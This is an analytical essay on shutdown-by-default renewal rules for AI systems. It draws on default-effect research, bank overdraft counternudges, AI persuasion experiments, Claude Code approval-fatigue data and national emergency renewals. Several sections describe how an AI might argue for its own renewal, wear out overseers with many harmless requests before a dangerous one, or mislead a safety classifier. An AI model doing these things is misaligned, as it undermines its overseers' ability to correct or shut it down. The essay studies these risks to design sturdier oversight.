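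A lapse can be a default of the second sort. Suppose that in 95 months out of 100, running an AI gains the firm 1 unit, and in the other five it loses the firm 30 units, while stopping it gives 0. Running it loses 0.55 units a month on average, so the managers should let it lapse. Yet they would see renewal pay off in 95 months out of 100, and they would have a 54% chance of getting through the first year without a bad month.

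### Which pull should win?

If renewing an AI takes real work, busy overseers will probably let it lapse in most cases. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) quotes O'Donoghue and Rabin's observation that people put off preparing for retirement unless the loss from a short delay outweighs the effort. Unlike retirement planning, renewal has a deadline, and overseers lose nothing by waiting until the last day, so busy ones will probably leave the decision until the final afternoon. Some will then miss the deadline if renewal takes three hours, but most will renew if it takes one click. A firm could make renewal harder by lengthening the form, but this would stop safe and unsafe AIs alike, because it tests the overseers' patience rather than the AI's safety.

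Attentive professionals, such as auditors whose job is to review the AI, have less reason to avoid the effort, but defaults can still influence them. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons mention a medical study in which defaults had large effects on whether doctors prescribed generic drugs. But a generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the branded one, so many doctors may not have minded which they prescribed. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, concludes that a nudge's effect depends on whether people already wanted the option, and that neither thinking carefully nor knowing about the nudge makes them less susceptible. An auditor with firm evidence either way should therefore follow it under both rules. In close cases, a year without trouble would probably tip the auditor towards renewal, unless the firm had explained that the rule means "stop when in doubt".

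Attachment should overcome the shutdown default most clearly among people who use the AI every day. They would notice a lapse the next morning, and filling out a renewal form takes little effort. Elections are a rough comparison, because voters have to act to keep an incumbent in office. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that status-quo bias alone would give the incumbent a 59 to 41 victory over a challenger whom voters otherwise liked equally well. Daily users may also know the AI's faults better than anyone, and some would vote against it for that reason. The others have seen it work on most days, which makes them similar to the participants who learned to reject a protective default.

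The makeup of the committee could therefore matter as much as the rule. If the routing firm gave all four votes to dispatchers who rely on the AI, the default would rarely take effect, whereas if it gave them to executives who never use the AI, the default would take effect often, but mainly because they were busy with other things.

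## Does a protective default survive a party that argues against it?

Almost none of those experiments included anyone trying to talk people out of the default, as an AI seeking renewal would. The closest precedent is an American rule that protected bank customers from certain fees by default. The banks stood to lose those fees, and they persuaded many of the customers who paid most of the fees to give up the protection. A default can survive an opponent like this, but much depends on who controls the question and how freely the opponent can talk to the people deciding.

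### The overdraft rule

Willis (2013) reports in *When Nudges Fail* that when customers spent more than their accounts held, most American banks used to cover the difference at their own discretion and charge a fee. In a 2006 sample, the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. A customer who repaid after a week was in effect paying interest of over 7,000% a year. The 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid more than 90% of the fees.

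From 2010, banks could no longer charge these fees on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases unless the customer had signed up for overdraft coverage. The regulators chose a default because research on pensions had shown that most people keep the default. To protect it, they required banks to get the customer's active consent, explain the fees in a separate notice, and give customers who didn't sign up the same account terms as those who did.

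Most people who overdrew seemed to want the protection. In a 2012 survey, over 75% of them said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Yet many customers agreed to pay the fees.

| Accounts | Share signed up for overdraft coverage |
|---|---|
| All accounts at a group of large banks, end of 2010 | 15% |
| Customers there with 4 to 10 overdrafts in half a year | 35% |
| Customers there with more than 10 | 45% |
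| Customers with more than 10, at the banks with the most sign-ups | 66% |
| New accounts at some of the large banks, by 2012 | over 50% |
| All accounts at community banks offering coverage | 60% |

The default held for most accounts at the large banks, but about three-quarters of customers never overdrew anyway, so the rule made little difference to them. The default held least often among the frequent overdrafters it was meant to help. Banks' overdraft income fell by less than 15%, by one estimate, although that income includes fees on cheques, which the rule didn't cover.

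The banks concentrated on their most valuable customers. Suppose a tenth of customers pay nine-tenths of the fees. If two-thirds of that tenth sign up and nobody else does, 93% of customers keep the default, but the bank keeps 60% of its fees. A renewal rule could likewise seem successful if a firm let 93% of its AI systems lapse on time, but the other 7% might be the ones that argued hardest because they had the most to gain from another month.

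### How the banks reversed the default's pull

The last section traced default effects to effort, attachment and endorsement. Banks turned each of these against the default, mostly without breaking the rules.

Banks made signing up almost effortless, with stamped reply cards and a button on the cash machine. Some stationed staff beside the machines to pitch it in person, or telephoned frequent overdrafters at home. New customers had to tick a box either way, so keeping the default took as much effort as giving it up. Banks kept asking customers who declined, and in one survey almost half of the people who had signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

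People should have grown attached to the default once they had lived with it, but the regulators let banks collect signatures before the rule took effect, while customers still had overdraft coverage. "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection," one bank wrote. A bank employee said that nearly everyone agreed once they heard that signing up would keep their account exactly as it was.

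The regulators' own model form weakened any implied endorsement of the default by putting the two choices side by side without showing which one was the default. Some banks added that most of their customers preferred to have the coverage. Others marked their letters as urgent or treated the rule's effective date as a deadline, so people who might have kept the default by putting off the decision felt they had to respond.

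Willis notes that none of this proves the people who signed up were worse off. Some may have wanted cover for an emergency. But many seem to have misunderstood the choice. In a survey reported by consumer groups, 60% of those who had signed up said they did so partly to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, but no such fee existed. In another survey, over half of the people who had recently paid one of these overdraft fees didn't believe they had ever signed up.

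### When defaults fail

Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a motivated party opposes it, that party has access to the people choosing, the choice is confusing, and the people choosing are unsure what they want. Pension enrolment also meets the last two conditions, since most employees understand their pension options no better than their overdraft options. The default succeeds there because employers and pension providers also want people to enrol.

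Confusion and uncertainty therefore make people rely on the default when nobody argues against it, but on the opponent's advice when somebody does. The overseers who would gain most from an unopposed shutdown default may also be the easiest to talk out of it.

Removing the opponent's motive can be enough to preserve a default. American credit card companies also needed customers' consent before charging them for going over their credit limit. But separate rules capped those fees at about $35 a month, and most companies decided that the income wasn't worth a campaign to get consent. This remedy would probably work less well on an AI, because writing another briefing costs it almost nothing, while a bank has to pay for letters and staff. Even a small gain may therefore justify the AI's effort.

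Sunstein (2017), in *Nudges that fail*, calls efforts like the banks' "counternudges". They are one of his two main reasons why defaults disappoint. The other is that people already have strong preferences. Willis mentions an experiment in which low-income taxpayers had part of their refund put into savings by default. They saved no more than people who had to ask for this, probably because they had already planned how to spend the money. Strong preferences could also protect overseers from an AI's persuasion. If managers have agreed in advance not to renew after three missed deliveries in a month, they have less need of the default or the AI's opinion.

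### Signing without checking

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar explain in *Rethinking Nudge* (2020) why confusion doesn't reliably keep people in a default. They distinguish the effort of leaving a default from the effort of finding out whether to leave it. When leaving takes one click and finding out takes days, they argue, many people leave on a hunch, whereas Sunstein had argued that people who lack information tend to stay put. When the default in pension plans was to save nothing, about 60% of American employees left it, and a similar share left the later default of saving 3% of pay. Few had the information such a complex decision requires.

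The four managers could do the same. In the earlier example, running a safe AI for a month gains them 1, running an unsafe one loses them 1, and the effort or blame involved in renewing subtracts 0.2. Suppose a full investigation would show for certain whether the AI is safe. For managers who would otherwise renew, its value is the chance that the AI is unsafe multiplied by 1.2, because they would avoid both the loss of 1 and the 0.2 for renewing. That value is 0.42 if they are 65% sure that the AI is safe, and it falls to 0.12 if a conversation with the AI makes them 90% sure.

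If the investigation costs 0.3, managers will investigate unless they have talked to the AI, in which case they will sign without checking. The AI can therefore get their signature by making it seem unnecessary to look at the evidence, without having to win an argument about it.

Shutdown by default still helps here because it gives managers more reason to investigate before they decide, provided that the AI hasn't already reassured them. Under continuation by default, managers who are 65% sure gain only 0.28 from investigating, because they would lose 0.2 by acting on bad news. They would leave the AI running without checking it.

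### When the opponent doesn't write the question

Online tracking shows why it matters who writes the request for consent. Website owners and app developers both want permission to track people for advertising. Website owners in Europe generally design their own consent banners or buy them from a supplier, while developers of iPhone apps have to use a prompt that Apple controls.

Many websites use that freedom much as the banks did. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites, in which 86% of the banners with a "reject" option used visual design to steer visitors towards accepting. In the field experiments of *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), highlighted "accept" buttons and ticked boxes substantially affected how many people accepted. Hiding the "reject" button has the largest effect. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that removing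 it from the first screen raises consent by 20 to 30 percentage points.

Apple introduced its tracking prompt in April 2021. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that it effectively changed the default from tracking to no tracking, and that it lets users stop apps from asking at all. The analytics company Adjust found that 16% of users agreed to tracking in May 2021 and 25% about a year later (IAPP, *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*).

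The totals don't support crediting Apple with the difference between these rates and those for websites. *Senseful Consense* also cites a 2023 study of a banner that let visitors accept, reject, close or adjust the settings. In that study, 24% accepted everything, almost the same as Apple's 25%. Another 33% adjusted the settings, and presumably some of them allowed tracking. Estimates for Apple's prompt vary just as widely. IT Brief UK reports figures of just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany from AppsFlyer, another analytics company.

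The two settings also differ in ways unrelated to who writes the question. A website banner interrupts visitors who came to read a page, and they may see dozens in a week. Cookies have uses besides tracking people for advertising. Someone who trusts a favourite app may not trust a website they will visit once.

Experiments that change only the question are more informative. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 American and British adults either the prompt Apple requires in other companies' apps or the one it uses for personalized advertising in its own. The prompt for other companies lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points. This was a survey, so people may behave differently on their own phones. But together with the finding on the missing "reject" button, the result suggests that whoever writes the question can often shift the answer by 10 to 30 points, roughly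 as much as switching the default does when nobody opposes it.

The experiment also shows that a third party isn't necessarily neutral. Apple sells advertising too, and it gave its competitors the question that fewer people say yes to.

Even the stricter prompt leaves apps some room to persuade. PhoneArena's *New report says increasing number of iOS users seeing the value* notes that Apple lets developers explain why users should allow tracking, and that some popular games reached opt-in rates of 75%. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) says rates have kept rising, probably helped by better prompts and messages. Adjust sells services to app marketers, so it has an interest in reporting good news. Still, its explanation fits what happened with overdrafts, where banks also learned to work within rules they couldn't change.

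### Does an AI seeking renewal meet the four conditions?

The routing AI easily meets the second condition because it works with the managers every day, and they have to deal with it to do their jobs. Reading its monthly report is one of their duties, whereas a bank had to get customers to open a letter.

The AI has a motive to argue against shutdown only if it prefers to stay on, and there is little evidence that current models do. But other parties may want the renewal too. The company that sold the AI earns money from it, and the dispatchers may dread going back to spreadsheets. Either could use the AI to argue for renewal even if the AI didn't care about the outcome.

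Whether the last two conditions apply depends largely on the overseers. Willis expects bank employees to choose overdraft coverage for themselves only when they want it, because they understand the product. Professional auditors should have a similar advantage with an AI whose work they can check. The advantage will be smaller if the AI handles thousands of bookings a week and nobody has decided how many mistakes are too many.

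Even sophisticated people may give up a protective default when the other side sets the agenda. In almost every American state, for example, shareholders can by default claim damages from directors who do their job carelessly. Directors draft the amendments that waive this right and control when shareholders vote on them, and 99 of the Fortune 100 companies have such a waiver. Many shareholders may think the waiver is a sensible bargain, though, because the threat of lawsuits could put good directors off.

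### How far can a conversation with an AI change people's views?

The banks relied on letters and sales staff, but an AI can hold a long conversation with each overseer. Recent experiments have measured the effects of such conversations.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

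In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and human experts, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and earned more if they did well. In conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, they moved people 8.3 points towards their side, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further. After the debaters spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

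The AI lost its lead only when the researchers slowed it down. It normally replied almost instantly, with messages averaging 294 words. When it had to write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half between messages, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense that someone had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

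Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) reported a less dramatic result in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. These chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as Hackenburg and colleagues' models wrote in a single reply. That may explain much of the difference, although the studies also used different models, instructions and issues.

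The persuasive effects fade. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the effect remained after five weeks, somewhat more than the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained after a month in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

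### Changing minds and getting signatures

A renewal needs a signature, and changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily produce one. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't get the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions. It also led more people to sign, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for doing so. A mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, worked best.

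Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters.

Under shutdown by default, the AI needs its supporters to turn up and sign. If the petition results carry over, that may be fairly easy, because a manager who already likes the routing AI needs only a little encouragement. The rule adds the most difficulty when undecided or hostile managers hold the deciding votes.

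An experiment with donations had a similar result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had an AI compete with professional fundraisers to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7. But signing a petition or giving away a few pence has little consequence for the person who does it, whereas an overseer who renews an unsafe system may have to answer for it.

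### Would this work on trained overseers?

None of these experiments had an AI argue for its own renewal or tested trained overseers. The listeners were mostly paid volunteers with no responsibility for the outcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research concentrated on public policy and on people in the United States and Britain. An overseer can consult logs and colleagues and has a professional reason to be suspicious, so the effect on an experienced auditor is probably smaller than 13 points, perhaps much smaller.

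Some of the obvious defences look weak, however. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and still 5.4 points among those at the 75th, though this comparison does not directly measure how far the AI moved each group. Telling people they were talking to an AI made no difference in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 participants rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence. It would be unwise to rely on overseers to sense when an AI is steering them.

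An AI can also reach overseers more easily than voters. Chen and colleagues stress that a political chatbot first has to get people to talk to it, which is expensive. But the managers have to hear from the routing AI every month as part of their job. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset in which people discussed one topic with the same AI model over four weeks, may provide better evidence on this kind of repeated contact.

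Because the effect fades, a delay between the managers' last conversation with the AI and their vote would help. Suppose they are 50% sure that the AI is safe, need to be 60% sure to renew, and become 13 points surer after a long conversation with it. (The 13 points are only illustrative, because agreement with a political statement isn't a probability of safety.) If they vote that afternoon, they are at 63% and renew. If they vote a month later and half of the effect has gone, they are at 56.5% and let the permission lapse. The delay would help only if the managers keep a written record of any sound evidence, since they may forget that too.

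### Setting the terms of the renewal

The firm has more control over its AI than regulators had over the banks. Willis explains that American free speech law makes it hard to restrict what banks tell their customers. Nothing similar stops the firm from deciding when its AI may ask for renewal, or what it may say.

Neither the AI nor, preferably, the company that sold it should write the question. Willis requires at minimum that doing nothing remain possible and lead to the default. A form that won't close until the manager ticks either "renew" or "do not renew" fails this test, because it replaces the shutdown default with a forced choice. A better form would state that the AI will stop on the 30th unless a majority signs, and ask each signatory for a reason. Apple's example shows the risk of giving the job to someone with interests of their own. A safety officer who takes the blame for accidents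 but not for idle lorries, for instance, might word the question too harshly.

The firm also has to decide whether the AI may address the overseers. A total ban would deprive them of its testimony, and it may know more than anyone about its own mistakes. A compromise is to let it submit one short written statement and answer questions in writing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so a statement would have about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. A limit on length would also make checking practical. If each claim takes ten minutes to check, 37 claims would take about six hours and 12 would take two.

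One request per review should be the limit. American tax preparers may ask customers only once for permission to use their tax details for marketing, and Willis suggests a similar rule for banks. Otherwise, some managers might sign just to stop the reminders, as many bank customers did. (Repeated approvals can also wear overseers down when nobody is pressing them.)

These limits won't work if the AI can reach the managers through other people. When Sweden introduced personal pension accounts, the government provided a cheap default fund and ran the process for leaving it. Investment firms couldn't control that process, so they advertised heavily, and the firms with the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people away from the default. The government had helped them by urging citizens to make their own choice. The routing AI could similarly spend the month telling dispatchers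 how badly they would manage without it. The firm could forbid the AI to discuss its renewal with staff and check its conversations for breaches, but remarks about how much time it has saved would be hard to police.

Evidence is the hardest part to remove from the AI's control, because much of it comes from the AI's own work. The managers could have someone else draw a random sample of bookings from the records and compare it with what customers and suppliers say happened. Willis considers a similar role for an independent expert whom customers would have to consult before leaving a default. Requiring this of millions of bank customers would be expensive and might deter those with good reason to leave, but the expense is much easier to justify for four managers who decide once a month.

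When a nudge isn't strong enough, Sunstein's last resort is to add incentives, mandates or bans. The firm could rule, for example, that an AI caught falsifying a booking record can't be renewed that month, whatever explanation it gives. That would stop the AI from talking its way out of the most serious findings, but it would also shut the AI down in the occasional month when its explanation was true.

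## Do overseers keep deciding, or does renewal become routine?

Rules about who may argue for renewal achieve little if the managers sign without reading. At the first renewal they will probably read everything. By the thirtieth, after two and a half years without a serious problem, they may not. The best evidence on this kind of fatigue comes from people who approve coding agents' actions many times a day. But renewal can also become routine for alert people if they want to keep what they are renewing, as the history of American national emergencies shows.

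### Approving commands all day

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software on a user's computer, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. This was a small version of shutdown by default, because each action was blocked until the user agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that constant clicking led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

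To find out whether people would notice a dangerous request, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

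A separate AI classifier that judges each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 that the classifier had let through, so adding human review would have raised the total to just 943.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and a developer with a real database at risk might look harder. The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that doesn't stop to ask gets more done. The company reports that business customers who used automated approval completed about 25% more code changes.

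Data from real use suggest the same thing, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. But an AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own approval mode.

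### What an approval rate can't show

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself prove that anyone was careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in 500 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only that one will approve 99.8%, more than Claude Code's users do. Those users may have refused few commands because of danger, since people also turn down harmless commands they don't want. The planted command is much better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer.

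The same problem arises with the four managers who review the routing AI. Suppose a diligent committee finds a good reason to refuse 3% of renewals, which matches the break-even renewal rate of 97% from the earlier example, and a careless one signs everything. The careless committee will renew twelve times in a row, but the diligent one has a 69% chance of doing so too. A year of unbroken renewals is therefore very weak evidence of which kind of committee the firm has.

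Borrowing Anthropic's method, the firm's safety staff could slip a faulty set of booking records into the review file twice a year and tell the managers about it before their vote took effect. If a careless committee notices such a fault 13.6% of the time and a diligent one 89% of the time, the careless committee has a 75% chance of missing both faults in a year, and the diligent one about a 1% chance. Missing both would be as strong a sign of carelessness as eleven years of monthly renewals without a refusal.

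### From one command to a whole system

A renewal comes up once a month, at a meeting held for the purpose, and covers everything the AI does, whereas a permission request concerns one small step, interrupts someone in the middle of another job, and holds up the work until they answer. People seem to look harder at larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

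That figure probably overstates how often managers would refuse renewal, though. Rejecting a plan is easy because the agent soon offers another, and many users may just have wanted the work done differently. A manager who refuses renewal has to accept whatever the firm loses while the AI is off.

Monthly reviews of one system would take over four years to reach the 50 requests after which the testers were catching so little, and the month between reviews may restore the managers' attention. But a firm that runs 50 AI systems and renews all their permissions on the last working day of the month would reach 50 requests in one afternoon. That firm would do better to spread the reviews out, or at least to change the order each month so that the same system doesn't always come last.

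An AI could also tire its overseers on purpose. If fatigue caused the testers' decline, an agent that asked for 50 harmless approvals before a dangerous one would cut the chance of a refusal by more than two-thirds. Anthropic's data don't show agents doing this. Still, the routing AI might send the managers dozens of minor requests in the days before a renewal, and limiting such requests would be an easy precaution.

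By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Overseers may therefore repeal a renewal rule because they are tired of filling in the form, even if an AI that wants the repeal has no good argument for it.

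### A reviewer that doesn't get tired

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, for users who hadn't chosen a setting themselves. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps on those plans. The agent's actions now go ahead unless the classifier blocks them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By the company's own measurements, fewer dangerous actions got through under this rule than under the earlier one, which required human consent.

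The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. Anthropic explains that the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. When the designers added the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier got worse at spotting actions that went too far. The routing firm could copy this design by giving one reviewer the booking records and the managers' instructions, but never the AI's briefing.

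In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, an early version of the classifier missed 17%. In most of those misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, one user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it took the user's approval of a similar action earlier as approval of the new one. A reviewer of renewals, human or not, could make the same mistake by treating last month's approval as consent to whatever the AI has started doing since.

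A classifier also checks only whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it, while the managers have to decide whether the firm should have this AI at all. If the same company supplies both the AI and the classifier, the two may share blind spots. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and renewing an AI that books every lorry seems to qualify.

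### Emergencies that outlast their causes

The national emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared in November 1979, is still in force. Fatigue is a poor explanation for its repeated renewal, because a president has to renew it only once a year and has staff to prepare the notice.

The yearly renewal was meant to prevent this. Little (2025) recounts in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four old emergencies still in effect. One dated from the bank runs of 1933. Another was from the Korean War, and presidents had used it to get powers for the war in Vietnam. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and makes each new emergency expire after a year unless the president renews it.

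About 48 national emergencies were in force in June 2026, based on the dates in *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives the same number. The president has since declared another, over power grid equipment made abroad. In September he renewed the post-9/11 emergency for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

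The Iranian emergency is the oldest, at 47 years. In The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), the president gives two reasons for keeping it: relations with Iran have not returned to normal, and agreements signed in January 1981 are still being carried out. A president could have given either reason in almost any year since. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Little that the emergency continues because it supports sanctions the government still wants, although the hostage crisis that prompted it ended in 1981.

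So each renewal may have been sensible foreign policy, made by people who were paying attention. But the question of whether there is still an emergency, which the Act was supposed to raise every year, has disappeared.

The oldest case is extreme. The Brennan Center lists 91 emergency declarations since 1979, and nearly half are no longer in force. Presidents ended most of those by order, sometimes while declaring a broader emergency in their place. In four cases, including the swine flu pandemic of 2009, nobody seems to have ended or renewed the emergency, so it presumably expired. An expiry date does end powers that nobody wants any longer.

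Another emergency declaration about Iran, from 1995, lapsed by accident for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come unusually early, in January 2017. The president renewed it anyway in March 2018. If the routing AI's permission had lapsed like that, the lorries would have stopped getting bookings, and someone would have noticed the same day.

Congress was supposed to be a second check. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, explains that the Act let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement and told it to consider doing so every six months. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't bypass the president this way. To end an emergency, Congress now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. It voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump declared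 at the southern border in 2019, and he vetoed both resolutions. POGO counts only one emergency that Congress has effectively ended, apparently the one for COVID-19.

The same emergency therefore has two defaults. It ends unless the president renews it, and it continues unless a very large majority of Congress votes to end it. Only the first default is protective, and the president, who uses the emergency powers, can override it.

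### Who signs, and who gains

Requiring more frequent renewal wouldn't necessarily stop it from becoming routine. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) describes emergency orders from the US Department of Energy that keep power plants running for up to 90 days at a time. The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, the department ordered it to stay open, citing a possible electricity shortage that summer. The day before that order expired, the department issued a second, citing high demand that would continue into other seasons and forecasts of growing demand from data centres. A third order, issued for much the same reasons, ran until February 2026.

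The department may have been right about demand, but it was judging its own case for keeping the plant open, and it didn't have to pay for the decision. The first 90 days cost a net $53 million, which plant owners can seek to recover from customers. The short interval did force the department to put its reasons in writing every three months, which gave opponents something to challenge. The department rejected all their requests to reconsider these orders, and several opponents went to court.

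Texas has a renewal procedure that does end some agencies. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies cease to exist on a set date, usually every twelve years, unless the legislature passes a law to keep them. Before that date, the agency must account for its work in writing, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission investigate it, and the commission, made up mostly of legislators, holds public hearings. In several hundred reviews since then, the state has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more. Most agencies survive, and many of those abolished were minor boards, but the review has still ended more agencies than one might expect given that it usually comes only once in twelve years.

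| What comes up for renewal | How often | Who decides | What renewal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national emergency | Every year | The president, who uses the powers | A short notice |
| An order to keep a power plant open | Every 90 days | The department that wants it open | A new order with reasons |
| A Texas state agency | Usually every 12 years | The legislature, after an outside review | A new law |

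These cases differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Dropping sanctions on a hostile government is also a bigger step than closing a licensing board. But who decides is probably important, because someone who benefits from a power can read a review closely and still renew the power. The effort that renewal takes also matters. A president can renew an emergency with a few sentences, whereas a Texas agency needs a bill to pass both houses, so hesitation and disagreement make it more likely to close.

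The rules on evidence differ just as much. Kranz points out that the National Emergencies Act neither defines an emergency nor requires the president to find particular facts before declaring one. Diamond (2026) notes in *One Emergency After Another* that the president extended a national energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. If a renewal requires no new facts, a lack of new evidence can't prevent it.

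Reformers want to change both who decides on renewal and what evidence they see. POGO proposes that an emergency expire after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it. Congress would then have to approve each yearly renewal after reading a report on how the president used the powers. The House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), introduced in June, would also require Congress to approve emergencies. Diamond doubts that such a reform can pass soon, because the president would almost certainly veto it. That is a good reason for a firm to settle who renews its AI before anyone has come to rely on the arrangement.

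At the routing firm, the equivalent of the president is a manager whose budget looks better every month the AI runs. Planted tests and shorter meetings won't change how that manager votes, but giving the vote to someone in another department might change the outcome. The renewal form could also require facts from the past month, such as which complaints came in and what the AI did for the first time. The questions need changing if a manager could copy last month's answers without anyone noticing.

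### How often should the managers review?

Suppose the managers can spare 120 hours a year between them. That allows 10 hours for each review if they review monthly, or about 20 minutes if they review daily. More frequent reviews leave less time for harm between them, but the managers may not find anything in 20 minutes.

A simple model shows how these effects combine. Say the AI develops a fault at a random moment, reviews come every *T* days, and each has a chance *d* of finding the fault. The first review comes *T*/2 days after the fault on average, and every review that misses it adds another *T* days. The fault therefore lasts, on average,

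*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) days.

Suppose also that the managers need some time to open the records and remember where they were, and that each hour of review after that has a 20% chance of finding the fault. The result depends heavily on how long the preparation takes.

| Interval | Time per review | Average life of a fault, if starting takes 15 minutes | The same, if starting takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
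| Daily | 20 minutes | About 55 days | Never found |
| Weekly | 2 hours 18 minutes | 16 days | 24 days |
| Monthly | 10 hours | 19 days | 20 days |
| Quarterly | 30 hours | 46 days | 46 days |
| Yearly | 120 hours | 183 days | 183 days |

Daily reviews do worse than quarterly ones here, because getting started takes up most of the 20 minutes. Quarterly reviews almost always find the fault, but by then it has lasted a month and a half on average. If the fault costs the firm £1,000 a day, the average loss is about £46,000, compared with £19,000 or £20,000 under monthly reviews.

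The model probably makes short intervals look better than they are, because it assumes that managers are as alert at the 300th review of the year as at the first. If they tire as the testers seemed to, daily reviews would look even worse. The model also assumes that refusals are never mistaken. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each review, a sound AI would have an 11% chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year of monthly reviews and a 97% chance in a year of daily ones.

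The firm can also check the AI between renewals. An automated check could look at every day's bookings and call in a person when something seemed wrong, while the managers kept the monthly vote. Even if the check had only a 20% chance of catching a given fault each day, independent of the other days, it would find the fault in 4.5 days on average. But a check that can't recognize a certain kind of fault will miss it every day, which is one reason to keep the monthly review.

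Following up alarms would leave the managers less time for reviews. The first stage of Anthropic's early classifier, a fast filter set to block doubtful actions, flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. If a daily check raised false alarms on the same share of days, the managers would get 31 a year. If each took an hour to follow up, they would have 7.4 hours for each monthly review instead of 10. Allowing 15 minutes to get started, their chance of finding a fault at a given review would fall from 89% to 80%. That seems acceptable, since the daily check would catch many faults within a week.

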